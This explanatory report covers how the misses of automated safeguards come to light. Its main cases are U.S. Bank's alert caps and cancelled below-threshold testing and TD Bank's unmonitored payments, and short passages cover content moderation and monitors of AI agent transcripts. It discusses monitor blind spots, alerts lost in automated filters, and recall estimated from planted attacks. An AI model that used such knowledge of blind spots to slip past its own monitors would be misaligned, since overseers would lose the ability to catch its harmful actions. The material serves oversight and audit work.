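# How the failures of AI safeguards are noticed: cases from banking, content moderation, code review and AI monitoring

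## Why a safeguard's misses are hard to see

An automated safeguard, or control, is a computer system meant to catch harmful or faulty items before they do damage. Organisations use these systems where there is too much material for people to read. Staff decide only on the items the software passes to them. Everything else goes through without a human decision, so the payment clears or the post stays up.

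This report covers four kinds of safeguard. Banks use transaction monitoring, software that searches customers' payments for signs of money laundering and other crime. Social media companies use content moderation systems to find posts that break the law or the platform's rules. Software teams use code review, in which each proposed change is checked before it is added to the product. AI models now do some of this checking and write much of the code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging in November 2026. Finally, AI companies use AI models to look for suspicious behaviour in transcripts of what their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI,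 describes this practice.

### The basic terms, and an example

The monitor is the part of a safeguard that examines each item and flags some as alerts. Most monitors give each item a score, or use an amount, and flag anything above a threshold. The simplest bank monitors produce a daily list of cash transactions over $10,000. More elaborate systems compare a payment with the customer's own history or with the accounts of similar customers, as the council of US bank regulators explains in its manual for examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

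A monitor can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, or false positive, when it flags a harmless item, and a miss, or false negative, when it fails to flag a harmful one. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall.

Take a monitor that examines 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 10,000 items, and 700 of those are harmful.

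| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 989,700 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 700 out of 10,000, or 7%, and recall is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The staff who review the alerts see 9,300 false alarms but none of the 300 misses, which make up about 1 in 3,300 of the 990,000 unflagged items.

So the staff know only the top row of the table. That row would be the same if the monitor had missed 3,000 harmful items instead of 300, which would lower recall to 19%. The staff cannot tell these two situations apart by studying the alerts, however carefully they do it.

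Measuring how often the monitor is right doesn't reveal its misses either. In the example it is right about 99% of the time, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. The same problem occurs with real data. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple filter out of ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, though it caught only 33% of the toxic comments. With no filter at all, accuracy would have been less than one percentage point lower. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't specify which ones, so a company could meet that wording by reporting the 95%.

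### What it costs to look

Precision is easy to measure by reading a random sample of alerts and counting the harmful ones. In the example, 1,000 alerts would contain about 70. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires finding misses among the items the monitor didn't flag. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random unflagged items has roughly a 74% chance of finding no misses, and may well be reassured by that result.

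Wei and colleagues calculated that people would have to read a random sample of 95,941 items to estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence. For the example's rate of 1 in 3,300, their formula gives about 317,000 items, or about 240,000 after the usual correction for sampling from a finite population. The corrected figure is around a quarter of everything the monitor let through.

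One recommended way to reduce the labelling is stratified sampling. A second classifier sorts the unflagged items into bins by how likely they are to be harmful. People then label a sample from each bin, with more labels where the answer is less certain, and a weighted average combines the results. The second classifier can be poor without biasing the estimate, since a human makes the final judgement on each sampled item. In tests on six Reddit forums, the method cut the required labelling by between 15% and 42%. This is a useful reduction, but even the largest cut leaves 58% of the labelling, which is still a lot of work when the original number is very large.

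### Complaints on one side, silence on the other

Organisations hear about false alarms without looking for them. Customers call when the bank freezes a payment, users appeal when a post is removed, and programmers complain about pointless review comments. The hours staff spend on false alerts also show up in budgets.

A miss can go unreported because the person who knows about it is often the one who caused it, and has good reason to keep quiet. Whoever is harmed may not find out for months, and even then may not know that a monitor examined the item and passed it.

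Now suppose a manager, tired of the complaints, raises the threshold. Alerts fall from 10,000 to 5,000, of which 600 are harmful. Precision rises from 7% to 12%, false alarms drop from 9,300 to 4,400, and the backlog shrinks. Every figure the manager can see has improved, but misses, which are not recorded, have risen from 300 to 400.

This may still be the right choice. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and staff with half as many alerts may investigate each one better. But the manager is trading fewer alerts for possibly more missed transactions, and can see only the alerts. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, reports detection and false-alarm rates together because the pair "distinguishes fewer false alarms from simply missing more". The researchers could measure both because they had 50 samples known to deserve an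 alert and 50 known not to. A bank has no such labels for last month's payments.

In December 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) proposed a rule that would have forbidden banks to alter their monitoring in order to file fewer reports of suspicious activity, or because they lacked the staff to review the alerts. The final rule, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, dropped the ban, as the law firm Skadden noted in *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016). It instead requires banks to document any part of the system that needs material improvement and their plans for fixing it. Banks must still design their thresholds to detect suspicious activity and keep checking that the thresholds remain relevant.

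### Three causes of a miss

A harmful item can get past a safeguard for three different reasons, and fixing one may do nothing about the others.

In the most familiar kind of miss, the monitor examines a harmful item but scores it too low. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only cash totals above $10,000 in a day. People who want to avoid attention know the figure and deposit slightly less. This is below-threshold evasion, which means arranging harmful activity so that each piece stays under the threshold. The filter has a blind spot, a kind of harmful item it systematically misses. The bank can narrow the blind spot with another rule, such as one that adds up $3,000 deposits over 15 days and flags them when they reach $30,000.

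Sometimes a missed item never reached the monitor. A branch's payments may not be connected to the system, or a category of transaction may drop out when one database copies to another. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help, because the item is never scored. Checking a sample of unflagged items also misses it if reviewers draw the sample from the monitor's own records, where the item does not appear. NYDFS therefore treats this separately from thresholds and says banks must identify every source of relevant data and verify that complete data flow into the system. GovAI similarly asks AI companies what fraction of model outputs they monitor.

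In the remaining case, the monitor raised an alert and nobody acted on it. This is a failure of the safeguard as a whole rather than of the monitor, but the damage is the same. If reviewers in the worked example wrongly close one in ten of the alerts on harmful items, the safeguard stops 630 harmful items, which lowers its effective recall from 70% to 63%.

When a monitor flags a large volume of material, a correct alert is more likely to be lost before a person sees it. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. The flagged transcripts go through further automated filters and summaries before any reach a human reader. If one of those filters wrongly discards an alert, the monitor's own score will not reflect the miss. GovAI points out that Anthropic has published how often its monitors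 flag test attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person.

Filing deadlines offer limited protection against alerts going unread. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), its formal notice to the Treasury, within 30 days of detecting the facts behind it, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under the guidance in the FFIEC manual, that period starts when someone has reviewed the transaction and judged it suspicious, not when the alert appears. The manual does call for a review within a reasonable time, but the filing deadline does not start while an alert waits to be read.

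### How a miss comes to light

Since the safeguard gives no sign of its own misses, the information has to come from somewhere else. There are seven main routes:

- Staff can test unflagged items, either at random or in a below-threshold test, which covers only those that scored just under the line.
- Someone can plant a known harmful item and see whether the safeguard catches it.
- A second checker, human or machine, can go over the same items, which helps to the extent that the two do not share the same errors.
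- The organisation can conduct a look-back, re-examining old items with a corrected or stronger monitor, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a newer model and a batch of contractors' chats that had run without its bioweapon filters, an episode covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
- Harm or complaints can appear downstream, for example when a customer finds money missing.
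- Insiders can report what they have seen, to a manager or to someone outside.
- Outside examiners, investigators or researchers can look for themselves.

Because known misses are scarce, testers can plant harmful items and count how many the monitor catches. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns an AI scanner that reads transcripts, gives about 100 as the number of known harmful cases needed for a useful estimate of recall. If 1 in 1,000 items is harmful, someone would have to read around 100,000 random items to find that many, whereas a tester can write them. But the result describes the monitor's performance on the tester's idea of an attack, and GovAI warns that such estimates are informative only if the planted attacks resemble real ones.

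An even easier but weaker check is to compare the monitor's flags with what staff happened to notice. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of high recall if employees catch only the obvious cases. The general problem, called selective labels, is that the truth is known only for items someone chose to investigate, and those are seldom a fair sample of the rest.

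Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much a safeguard misses. Without access to Reddit's internal systems, Wei and colleagues labelled a few hundred visible comments from each of the six forums and estimated what share of personal attacks human and automated moderation had removed. The estimates ranged from about 10% on a politics forum to 84% on a legal advice forum. Both are upper limits, because the researchers counted every removed comment as a personal attack. A sample this small was enough because the attacks were common, making up between 1.5% and 7% of visible comments. It would reveal almost nothing about a harm that occurs once in 3,300 items.

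The largest body of evidence on how misses surface in ordinary business concerns employees who defraud their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 such cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method according to CFO Brew's *employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and vendors. Many of these organisations may have had no automated monitor, so the figures are only a rough guide to how such monitors fail, but they suggest that detection depends heavily on somebody deciding to speak up. A typical fraud had been running for 12 months before anyone detected it, and that figure leaves out the frauds that nobody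 has found yet.

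## U.S. Bank: a test below the alert threshold, and its cancellation

For about five years U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, tested samples of activity that fell just below the threshold for an alert. It repeatedly found activity that it should have reported. In April 2012 the bank cancelled these tests and kept its limits on alerts.

Three government documents record the case. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports (SARs), set out the violations and a $185 million penalty in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York filed a *Complaint* (2018), which contains allegations, asking a court to enforce that penalty. The same office agreed to defer criminal charges against the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, which accepted the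 office's *Statement of Facts* as accurate as part of the deal.

### How scores became alerts

From 2004 to 2014, U.S. Bank monitored transactions with SearchSpace, a commercial program that combined risk scores with fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense.

Each month, the scoring part, Security Blanket, scored each transaction on how unusual it was for that customer. It then combined the scores for each account or customer and turned the highest totals into alerts. The rules, which the bank called Queries, searched the same data for particular signs of suspicious activity. An investigator reviewed the alerts and decided whether to file a SAR.

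U.S. Bank followed the software vendor's advice and fixed the number of alerts, rather than choosing a risk score and investigating everything at or above it. According to the complaint, the monthly limit for Security Blanket fell from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

A cap like this is a threshold that changes with the volume of activity. Suppose 1,000 accounts a month score high enough to be worth investigating and the cap is 500, so investigators see half of them. If the bank then buys a competitor and the 1,000 becomes 2,000, investigators still see 500, which is now a quarter, though nobody has changed a setting. Some accounts that would have raised an alert before the purchase no longer do, because other accounts score higher.

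In internal memoranda, the bank usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for the Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the six of its 22 Queries that produced the most alerts. Some Queries on wire transfers went through a "triage" that had much the same effect. In June 2013, those Queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100, according to the Statement of Facts.

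The bank also had a rule that stopped the Queries from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. A consultant later examined the effect of the rule on three Queries in 2013. The rule had suppressed as many as 6,000 "productive" alerts according to the complaint, or about 6,888 according to FinCEN's assessment.

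Staffing explains most of this. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 anti-money-laundering investigators. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it had 32 investigators according to the complaint and 30 according to the assessment. Years earlier, an employee had noted that the number of alerts the bank reviewed depended increasingly on staffing, and had called this "a risk item".

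A new anti-money-laundering officer, who arrived in 2012, ordered an end to the Security Blanket limit. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, but staff chose scores that would reproduce the old limit of 500. Anyone inspecting the settings would have seen an ordinary threshold. The Statement of Facts puts the monthly number of alerts after the change at between 380 and 610.

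### The test and its results

The bank ran its below-threshold test from 2007 to April 2012. The Statement of Facts has the fullest account of the method:

1. Staff chose the Queries to test, of which there were four by 2011.
2. Each month they drew a small sample of items that had missed the alert threshold by less than 10%. For a Query with a limit of $50,000, say, that would mean items between $45,000 and $50,000.
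3. Investigators reviewed these items, which they would not normally have seen, and the bank filed SARs on the suspicious ones.
4. Staff divided the number of SARs by the number of items reviewed. A high rate meant that the threshold should come down.

In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer at the time told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 sampled items had led to a SAR. The memo gives this as 26%, but the correct figure is 36%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the test reported that SAR rates for the four Queries had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year. The complaint gives the same range, while FinCEN's assessment gives an average of 50%. The range and the average are compatible if some Queries had much higher SAR rates than others.

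These rates are very high. In the first section's example, a manager raised the threshold and lost 5,000 alerts, of which 100, or 2%, were harmful. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the field, reports that over 98% of alarms in some systems are false positives. At U.S. Bank, about half of the items just below the threshold deserved a report, so each extra hour of investigation there would have found an unusually large number of reportable cases.

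A SAR isn't proof of a crime. *AMLgentex* (2025), a project that simulates bank data for research, notes that investigators sometimes report a transaction out of caution, and that banks rarely learn promptly whether a report led to a conviction. But the law requires banks to report suspicion, so the SAR rate was a sensible way to check whether U.S. Bank was meeting its duty.

### Why the bank stopped testing

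Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them. They couldn't, because the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. The bank ended the test instead.

The minutes gave a different reason, which was that most of the customers the test identified as suspicious would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed in the ordinary way. The employee who proposed this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had risen above the threshold. The argument would have been weak even if it were correct, because money can leave an account long before the account's score rises enough to trigger a review. The Statement of Facts calls the explanation pretextual. The minute-taker left out the real reason partly because the bank's regulator could ask to see the minutes.

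That regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had repeatedly warned officials against basing the level of monitoring on the size of the staff. The anti-money-laundering officer had already written in the 2009 memo that a regulator "could very easily argue" for more alerts on the basis of the tests. When a test finds suspicious activity that the monitoring missed, it creates a record that the bank knew, which gives managers who don't intend to act a reason not to test.

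Independent validation, in which someone with no stake in the system checks whether it works, ought to counter this incentive. The OCC found in 2008 that U.S. Bank had not properly validated SearchSpace. In 2010 it found that the bank had validated the software, but had assigned the work to the person mainly responsible for running it. From then into 2013, the SearchSpace manager regularly wrote a validation document and asked a colleague to read and sign it. According to the complaint, the manager assured this colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything. The manager wrote that an outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands".

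### How the regulator found out

In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents that indicated monthly targets for Security Blanket alerts and some results of the below-threshold test. The regulator therefore had part of the evidence years before it acted. Bank officials withheld the fact that staffing determined the limits, including when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts.

Compliance officials also concealed the practice from the bank's own management. When new compliance officers arrived in 2012, the outgoing chief compliance officer told them that the OCC knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. In 2013 the new officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that mentioned "manipulation of system output through use of alert caps". The former compliance chief, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references to caps. That year the former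 anti-money-laundering officer described the programme to another senior manager as "smoke and mirrors".

In about February 2014 the OCC assigned a new examiner who had previously worked at U.S. Bank. The examiner, presumably helped by that experience, found evidence that the bank was restricting alerts and started asking questions. For several months, staff who knew about the caps gave incomplete answers. Eventually the new anti-money-laundering officer learned that the OCC had not known about the caps after all and went to the bank's new chief risk officer, who had the bank hire outside lawyers in June 2014.

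By then the test had been over for two years, and its first worrying results were even older. The bank's own staff had found the misses using a sound method, but it took a long time for the findings to reach someone who would act on them.

The penalties came in February 2018. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the prosecutors' press release, puts the amount due under the criminal agreement at $528 million, including $75 million for the OCC. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty, of which $70 million was in addition to that amount. The Federal Reserve (2018) imposed another $15 million and ordered the company to set up procedures for answering examiners completely. The total was $613 million.

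FinCEN separately fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and staff had warned in memos that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". Penalties on individuals at least give managers a personal risk to weigh against the cost of hiring.

The criminal case also covered the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a jury convicted in 2017. SearchSpace had flagged an account belonging to Tucker's brother in April 2011. The analyst asked the branch for an explanation, but a branch employee hesitated to contact such a valuable customer. With the 30-day filing deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without a SAR. That September, news organisations published investigations of Tucker's business. The bank then closed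 some of the accounts but kept others open, and received more than $176 million from the business. It filed a SAR only after prosecutors sent a subpoena in November 2013. A higher limit on alerts would not have helped, since the software had already flagged the brother's account.

### What the look-back recovered

Under a 2015 settlement with the OCC, the bank re-examined old transactions with the limits removed and other faults corrected. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering transactions worth $719,465,772, according to both the complaint and the Statement of Facts. FinCEN's assessment gives the same number of SARs but breaks it down differently from the complaint:

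| Part of the look-back | Complaint | FinCEN's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers | 136 SARs, over $120 million | 162 SARs, over $380 million (includes cash vault services) |
| Alert caps, periods within July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 SARs, over $220 million | 987 SARs, over $220 million |
| Queries, September 2015 to February 2016 | Not listed | 541 SARs, over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers | 431 SARs, over $12 million | 431 SARs, over $12 million |
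| Sum of the SARs listed | 1,554 | 2,121 |

Only the assessment's figures add up to the total. The complaint's list is 567 short, mainly because it leaves out the later review of Queries.

FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs to suppressed alerts. These make up 72% of the late reports but, at a little over $318 million, less than half of their total value. A larger share of the value came from high-risk customers, whose risk the bank had rated without considering facts such as their occupation and citizenship.

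The Western Union reports had a different cause. From 2009 to 2014, people without an account could send money through Western Union at the bank's branches, and SearchSpace never received those transfers. Branch employees who noticed something odd could fill in a referral form, but the anti-money-laundering team didn't investigate these referrals until June 2013. The below-threshold test couldn't cover the transfers because they had no scores.

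The look-back covered mostly six-month periods, while the caps had been in force for at least five years. The full number of missed reports is therefore larger than 2,121, but multiplying it by ten to estimate the five-year total would be a guess, because volumes and limits changed over time.

### What a small sample can show

In 2014 the bank hired a consultant to estimate what the caps had missed. The consultant sampled 68 accounts that Queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits, and judged 26 of them (38%) "productive or potentially productive", meaning that it could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. This is a looser standard than the one for filing a SAR. In a second sample of 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit, the consultant judged 21 (22%) the same way.

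Samples this small leave a wide margin of error. If the consultant chose the accounts at random, the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 50% for the Queries and about 15% to 31% for Security Blanket. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. Narrowing the interval for the Queries to five percentage points either way would take a sample of about 360.

But the bank didn't need a precise figure to decide what to do. Even at 28%, the consultant could not explain activity in more than one in four of the accounts the bank was ignoring. Five years earlier, the 47 items in the 2009 memo had been enough to reach the same conclusion, even with an interval of about 24% to 50%.

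Neither the bank's test nor a sample like it can measure the monitor's recall. Suppose 100,000 accounts fall below a threshold, 1,000 of them within 10% of it, and a test finds that 38% of those 1,000 are suspicious. That implies about 380 missed accounts close to the threshold, but the total also depends on the other 99,000, which the test doesn't cover. If 0.1% of those are suspicious, there are another 99 misses, for a total of 479. If 2% are, there are another 1,980, for a total of 2,360.

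Applying the 38% to all 100,000 accounts would be a much worse mistake, giving 38,000 misses. If the scores are a useful measure of suspicion, the share of suspicious accounts should fall as the scores fall. Nobody can know how fast it falls without investigating lower-scoring accounts, and accounts involved in laundering that the scoring doesn't detect may have any score below the threshold, including the very lowest.

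The later figures from U.S. Bank fit this pattern. The look-back was much wider than the test and yielded one SAR for every 11 new alerts, or about 9%. The consultant also estimated that a Security Blanket limit of 1,000 rather than 500 between April 2006 and December 2008 would have produced 561 more SARs. The higher limit would have added up to 16,500 alerts over those 33 months, so the yield could have been as low as 3%. These comparisons are rough, since the periods and methods differ and one SAR can cover several alerts, but they suggest that the yield of 30% to 80% near the threshold did not continue far below it.

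So a below-threshold test is a good guide to whether a bank should move its alert threshold. The bank can repeat the test after each change to find the point where further review stops being worthwhile.

### Structuring: staying below the line on purpose

Most activity just below a threshold is there by chance, but some customers keep their transactions below it deliberately. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Congress created the requirement in 1970, and by the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums into smaller transactions to avoid it. This is called structuring, or smurfing, and Congress made it a crime in 1986. Several of the SARs that U.S. Bank filed late as a result of its look-back concerned structuring.

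A customer might deposit $9,500 in cash on each of four days in one week. A rule that checks each deposit separately passes all four. A rule that checks the week's total, $38,000, flags the account if the limit is, say, $25,000. Both rules use records the bank already has, but the second examines them in larger units.

The weekly rule will also flag a busy restaurant that banks its takings every evening, so an investigator still has to work out which flagged customers are structuring. The Dutch Banking Association, in *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, treats basic structuring as a simple risk that rules can often handle, though it advises banks to check this by testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department may raise long-standing reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*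 (2026). If it raises the $10,000 threshold, banks will have to reset any rules they built around it.

The choice of unit also matters for machine learning. *TRACK* (2026) compares models that score an account from its many transactions. Averaging over all the transactions can dilute the evidence from a few suspicious ones. Models that select the most informative transactions kept that evidence without a comparable rise in false alerts.

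Banks also set their own thresholds and keep them confidential, which works only as long as nobody leaks them. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) devised a test for such leaks. If launderers know the threshold and want to make as few payments as possible, there should be unusually many payments just below it and unusually few just above.

The test sorts payments into a histogram by size, on a logarithmic scale. It fits a smooth curve to the parts of the histogram away from the threshold, then uses the curve to predict how many payments there would be near the threshold if nobody were avoiding it. The share of manipulated payments is

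ζ = (observed − predicted, just below the threshold) + (predicted − observed, just above it).

For example, if the curve predicts that 4.0% of all payments fall just below and 3.0% just above, but the bank finds 4.3% and 2.8%, then ζ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5%. To guard against chance results, the method redraws the data 10,000 times and requires ζ to be above zero in at least 95% of the draws.

In simulations with 250,000 payments, the test usually detected smurfing even when it affected only 0.1% of them. With 50,000 payments, it missed smurfing at 0.1%, or about 50 payments, but caught it at 0.5%. In real payments from 2019 at Spar Nord, the Danish bank where Jensen works, it found no sign of a leak. The bank later retired one of the thresholds, and payment sizes didn't change detectably in the short periods the researchers compared.

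This is mildly reassuring, but the method depends on launderers clustering near the threshold. It would miss those cautious enough to stay well below it, and any laundering unrelated to the threshold.

### Estimating the miss rate today

Money laundering is harder to count than most financial crime because it has no direct victim who might notice and complain. Banks therefore have to estimate what share of it their monitoring catches.

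The Dutch Banking Association describes sampling cases below the alert threshold, as U.S. Bank did, though the sample can also be random and cover lower scores. The association warns that samples tend to be small because analysts are scarce, and that analysts often review the sampled cases more quickly than real alerts, without contacting the customer. The resulting SAR rate may not be comparable with the normal one. Another method is to plot how the share of suspicious cases changes with the score above the threshold and extend the curve below it. This takes little work, but it assumes that the pattern continues among cases that nobody has reviewed.

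A bank could also train a model on past alerts, whose outcomes it knows, and use it to estimate how many suspicious transactions are among the unreviewed ones. *Laundromats* (Van de Pol, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this with eight types of model on two artificial datasets of 180 million transactions each. Because the data were artificial, the true miss rates were known, and they ranged from 73% to 99%. The models' estimates ranged from 16% to 65%, all below the lowest true rate. A bank that relied on such a model would probably have thought its monitoring far better than it was, because past alerts come only from transactions that crossed an existing threshold, and these turned out to be a poor guide to the rest.

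Researchers also use alert caps, which they call alert budgets. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes two ways to set a threshold. One allows a fixed number of alerts per 10,000 transactions, and the other requires at least 90% of alerts to be correct. Both aim to catch as much laundering as possible within those limits. Under the 90% requirement, the simplest model in the comparison raised no false alarms but caught only 0.35% of the laundering. The results would need recalibrating on real transactions before any bank could use them, but they show that a model can miss almost all laundering even when every alert it raises is correct.

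Every bank has a limited number of investigators, so it has to limit how many alerts it investigates. The researchers could measure how much laundering their own limit missed because their data labeled which transactions were laundering. U.S. Bank's below-threshold test was a partial substitute for those labels, and it gave the bank a basis for deciding how many investigators to hire.

Some banks now face the same choice at a second point in the process, because they use a machine-learning model to sort the alerts their rules produce and automatically close those it rates as unlikely to lead to a SAR. The Dutch Banking Association says these banks must decide how much missed suspicious activity they will tolerate and show that their controls still work. That requires people to keep reviewing a sample of the closed alerts, and enough investigators to act on what they find.

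## TD Bank: payments the monitoring system never examined

U.S. Bank could look just below its alert threshold to find some of the suspicious transactions it had missed, because its software had scored them. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had a more basic problem because 92% of its transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, worth about $18.3 trillion, never reached its monitoring software.

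In October 2024 TD Bank became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* As part of the plea, the bank admitted to a long Statement of Facts. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives a fuller account of who knew what and when, though TD Bank neither admitted nor denied the parts that go beyond its plea.

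### What the software didn't receive

TD Bank installed the software in 2008 with the vendor's ready-made detection rules, which banks call scenarios. From about 2011, the bank did not monitor domestic ACH payments, most cheques, transfers between accounts at TD Bank and many other kinds of transaction. The ACH (Automated Clearing House) network carries wages, benefits and bill payments between US banks.

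The unexamined share was 92% by number of transactions but 74% by value, because the software did receive many of the larger payments. The figures in the Statement of Facts imply that it examined about 1.3 billion transactions averaging roughly $5,000 and didn't examine 14.6 billion averaging roughly $1,250. A bank that can't monitor everything can reasonably start with the larger payments, and many of the small ones were presumably wages and household bills, but TD Bank had not systematically reviewed its exclusions since 2008.

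A gap of this size limits recall however good the monitor is. Overall recall is the share of harmful items that reach the monitor, multiplied by the share of those it flags. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of the harmful items it receives but receives only 26% of them, which is the share of TD Bank's money that the software examined. Overall recall is then 0.26 × 0.70, or 18%. A monitor that flags 90% would raise this only to 23%. Sending every payment to the original monitor would raise it to 70%, if it did equally well on the new ones. TD Bank's real recall is unknown, since nobody knows how much laundering went through the unmonitored payments.

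The rules for the payments that did reach the monitoring system were out of date. By its own admission, the bank added no scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, and it removed at least nine. (FinCEN mentions a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so either most of them came in 2013 or the bank stopped adding them a little later.) In about 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses. It planned to adjust them and switch them back on, but left them off for 11 years.

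Some payments reached the software but had almost no chance of raising an alert. In 2017 TD Bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and by 2023 its customers had made about 300 million Zelle transactions worth $75 billion. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged accounts that took in $10,000 or sent $9,000 within five days. Zelle customers could move at most $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so reaching even the lower threshold meant using 90% of the 30-day limit within five days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month, but still cited these scenarios to the OCC, its main regulator, as evidence that it monitored Zelle.

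### The three networks

Three money-laundering networks moved at least $671 million through the bank, and employees noticed all three. The amounts in the Statement of Facts for each network add up to only about $636 million, and it does not itemise the rest.

Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, was behind the largest money-laundering scheme, at about $474 million. Sze carried cash into branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and deposited it in accounts in other people's names. Sze also gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. In February 2021 one employee asked how this was not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is".

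Branches sent referral forms about Sze's network to the anti-money-laundering team, which was understaffed and had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending forms about customers it already knew of, unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk. Sze's companies also stood out in a regular report on large cash transactions. The report went only to the executive in charge of anti-money-laundering compliance at the US bank, who did not read it carefully. According to FinCEN, the executive's only comment on it in this period was a request to receive it quarterly instead of monthly.

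The second network posed as a jewellery and precious-metals business and moved about $123 million. Its main account took in more than $122 million in cash without triggering an automated alert. One of the scenarios the bank had switched off in 2011 would have raised about 161 alerts on that account, and another 271 on business accounts that Sze's network controlled. Branch employees sent in two referrals, and in one they described the deposits as excessive for the industry. The bank filed no SAR until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022, after the network had moved nearly $120 million over 13 months.

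The third network moved $39 million by wiring money into TD Bank accounts and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia. In April 2019 a new analysis team at the bank spotted this pattern across 74 accounts and recommended, among other things, checking whether employees were helping the launderers. Senior executives saw versions of the analysis that summer and autumn, but the bank adopted none of the recommendations in the following 18 months. Withdrawals in Colombia from all TD Bank accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Five employees had been helping launderers, but the bank identified their role only after law enforcement arrested one of them in October 2023.

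### Who knew about the gap, and who acted

The missing payments were no secret among the bank's anti-money-laundering staff. The main events ran in this order:

| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Anti-money-laundering staff | Proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments; a senior manager refused |
| 2013 | OCC and FinCEN | Fined the bank $37.5 million over a Ponzi scheme; the OCC called for procedures for developing new scenarios |
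| 2017 | Staff assessing coverage | Reported "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic payments |
| 2018 | OCC | Criticised delays in the bank's anti-money-laundering technology |
| 2018 and 2020 | Internal audit | Found an outdated list of high-risk countries, then scenario reviews overdue since 2017 |
| 2019 and 2020 | An employee | Raised the ACH and cheque gap with supervisors, without success |
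| August 2023 | Managers preparing a new system | Found that it would cover far more payments than the old one |
| August 2023 to February 2024 | Executives | Received at least four presentations on the difference; told no regulator |

The bank began to deal with the gap only after one of its regulators became aware of it.

The coverage assessments after 2017 wrongly listed ACH payments as monitored because the software received international ones, a small part of the total. According to FinCEN, nobody had ever checked which transaction types the software covered. Internal audit should have found the mistake, but it did not properly test the coverage assessments. Its audits of the risk assessment process checked whether controls existed, but not whether staff used them properly. So auditors and regulators spent years criticising real faults, such as old lists and late projects, while the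 largest one, the gap in monitoring, continued.

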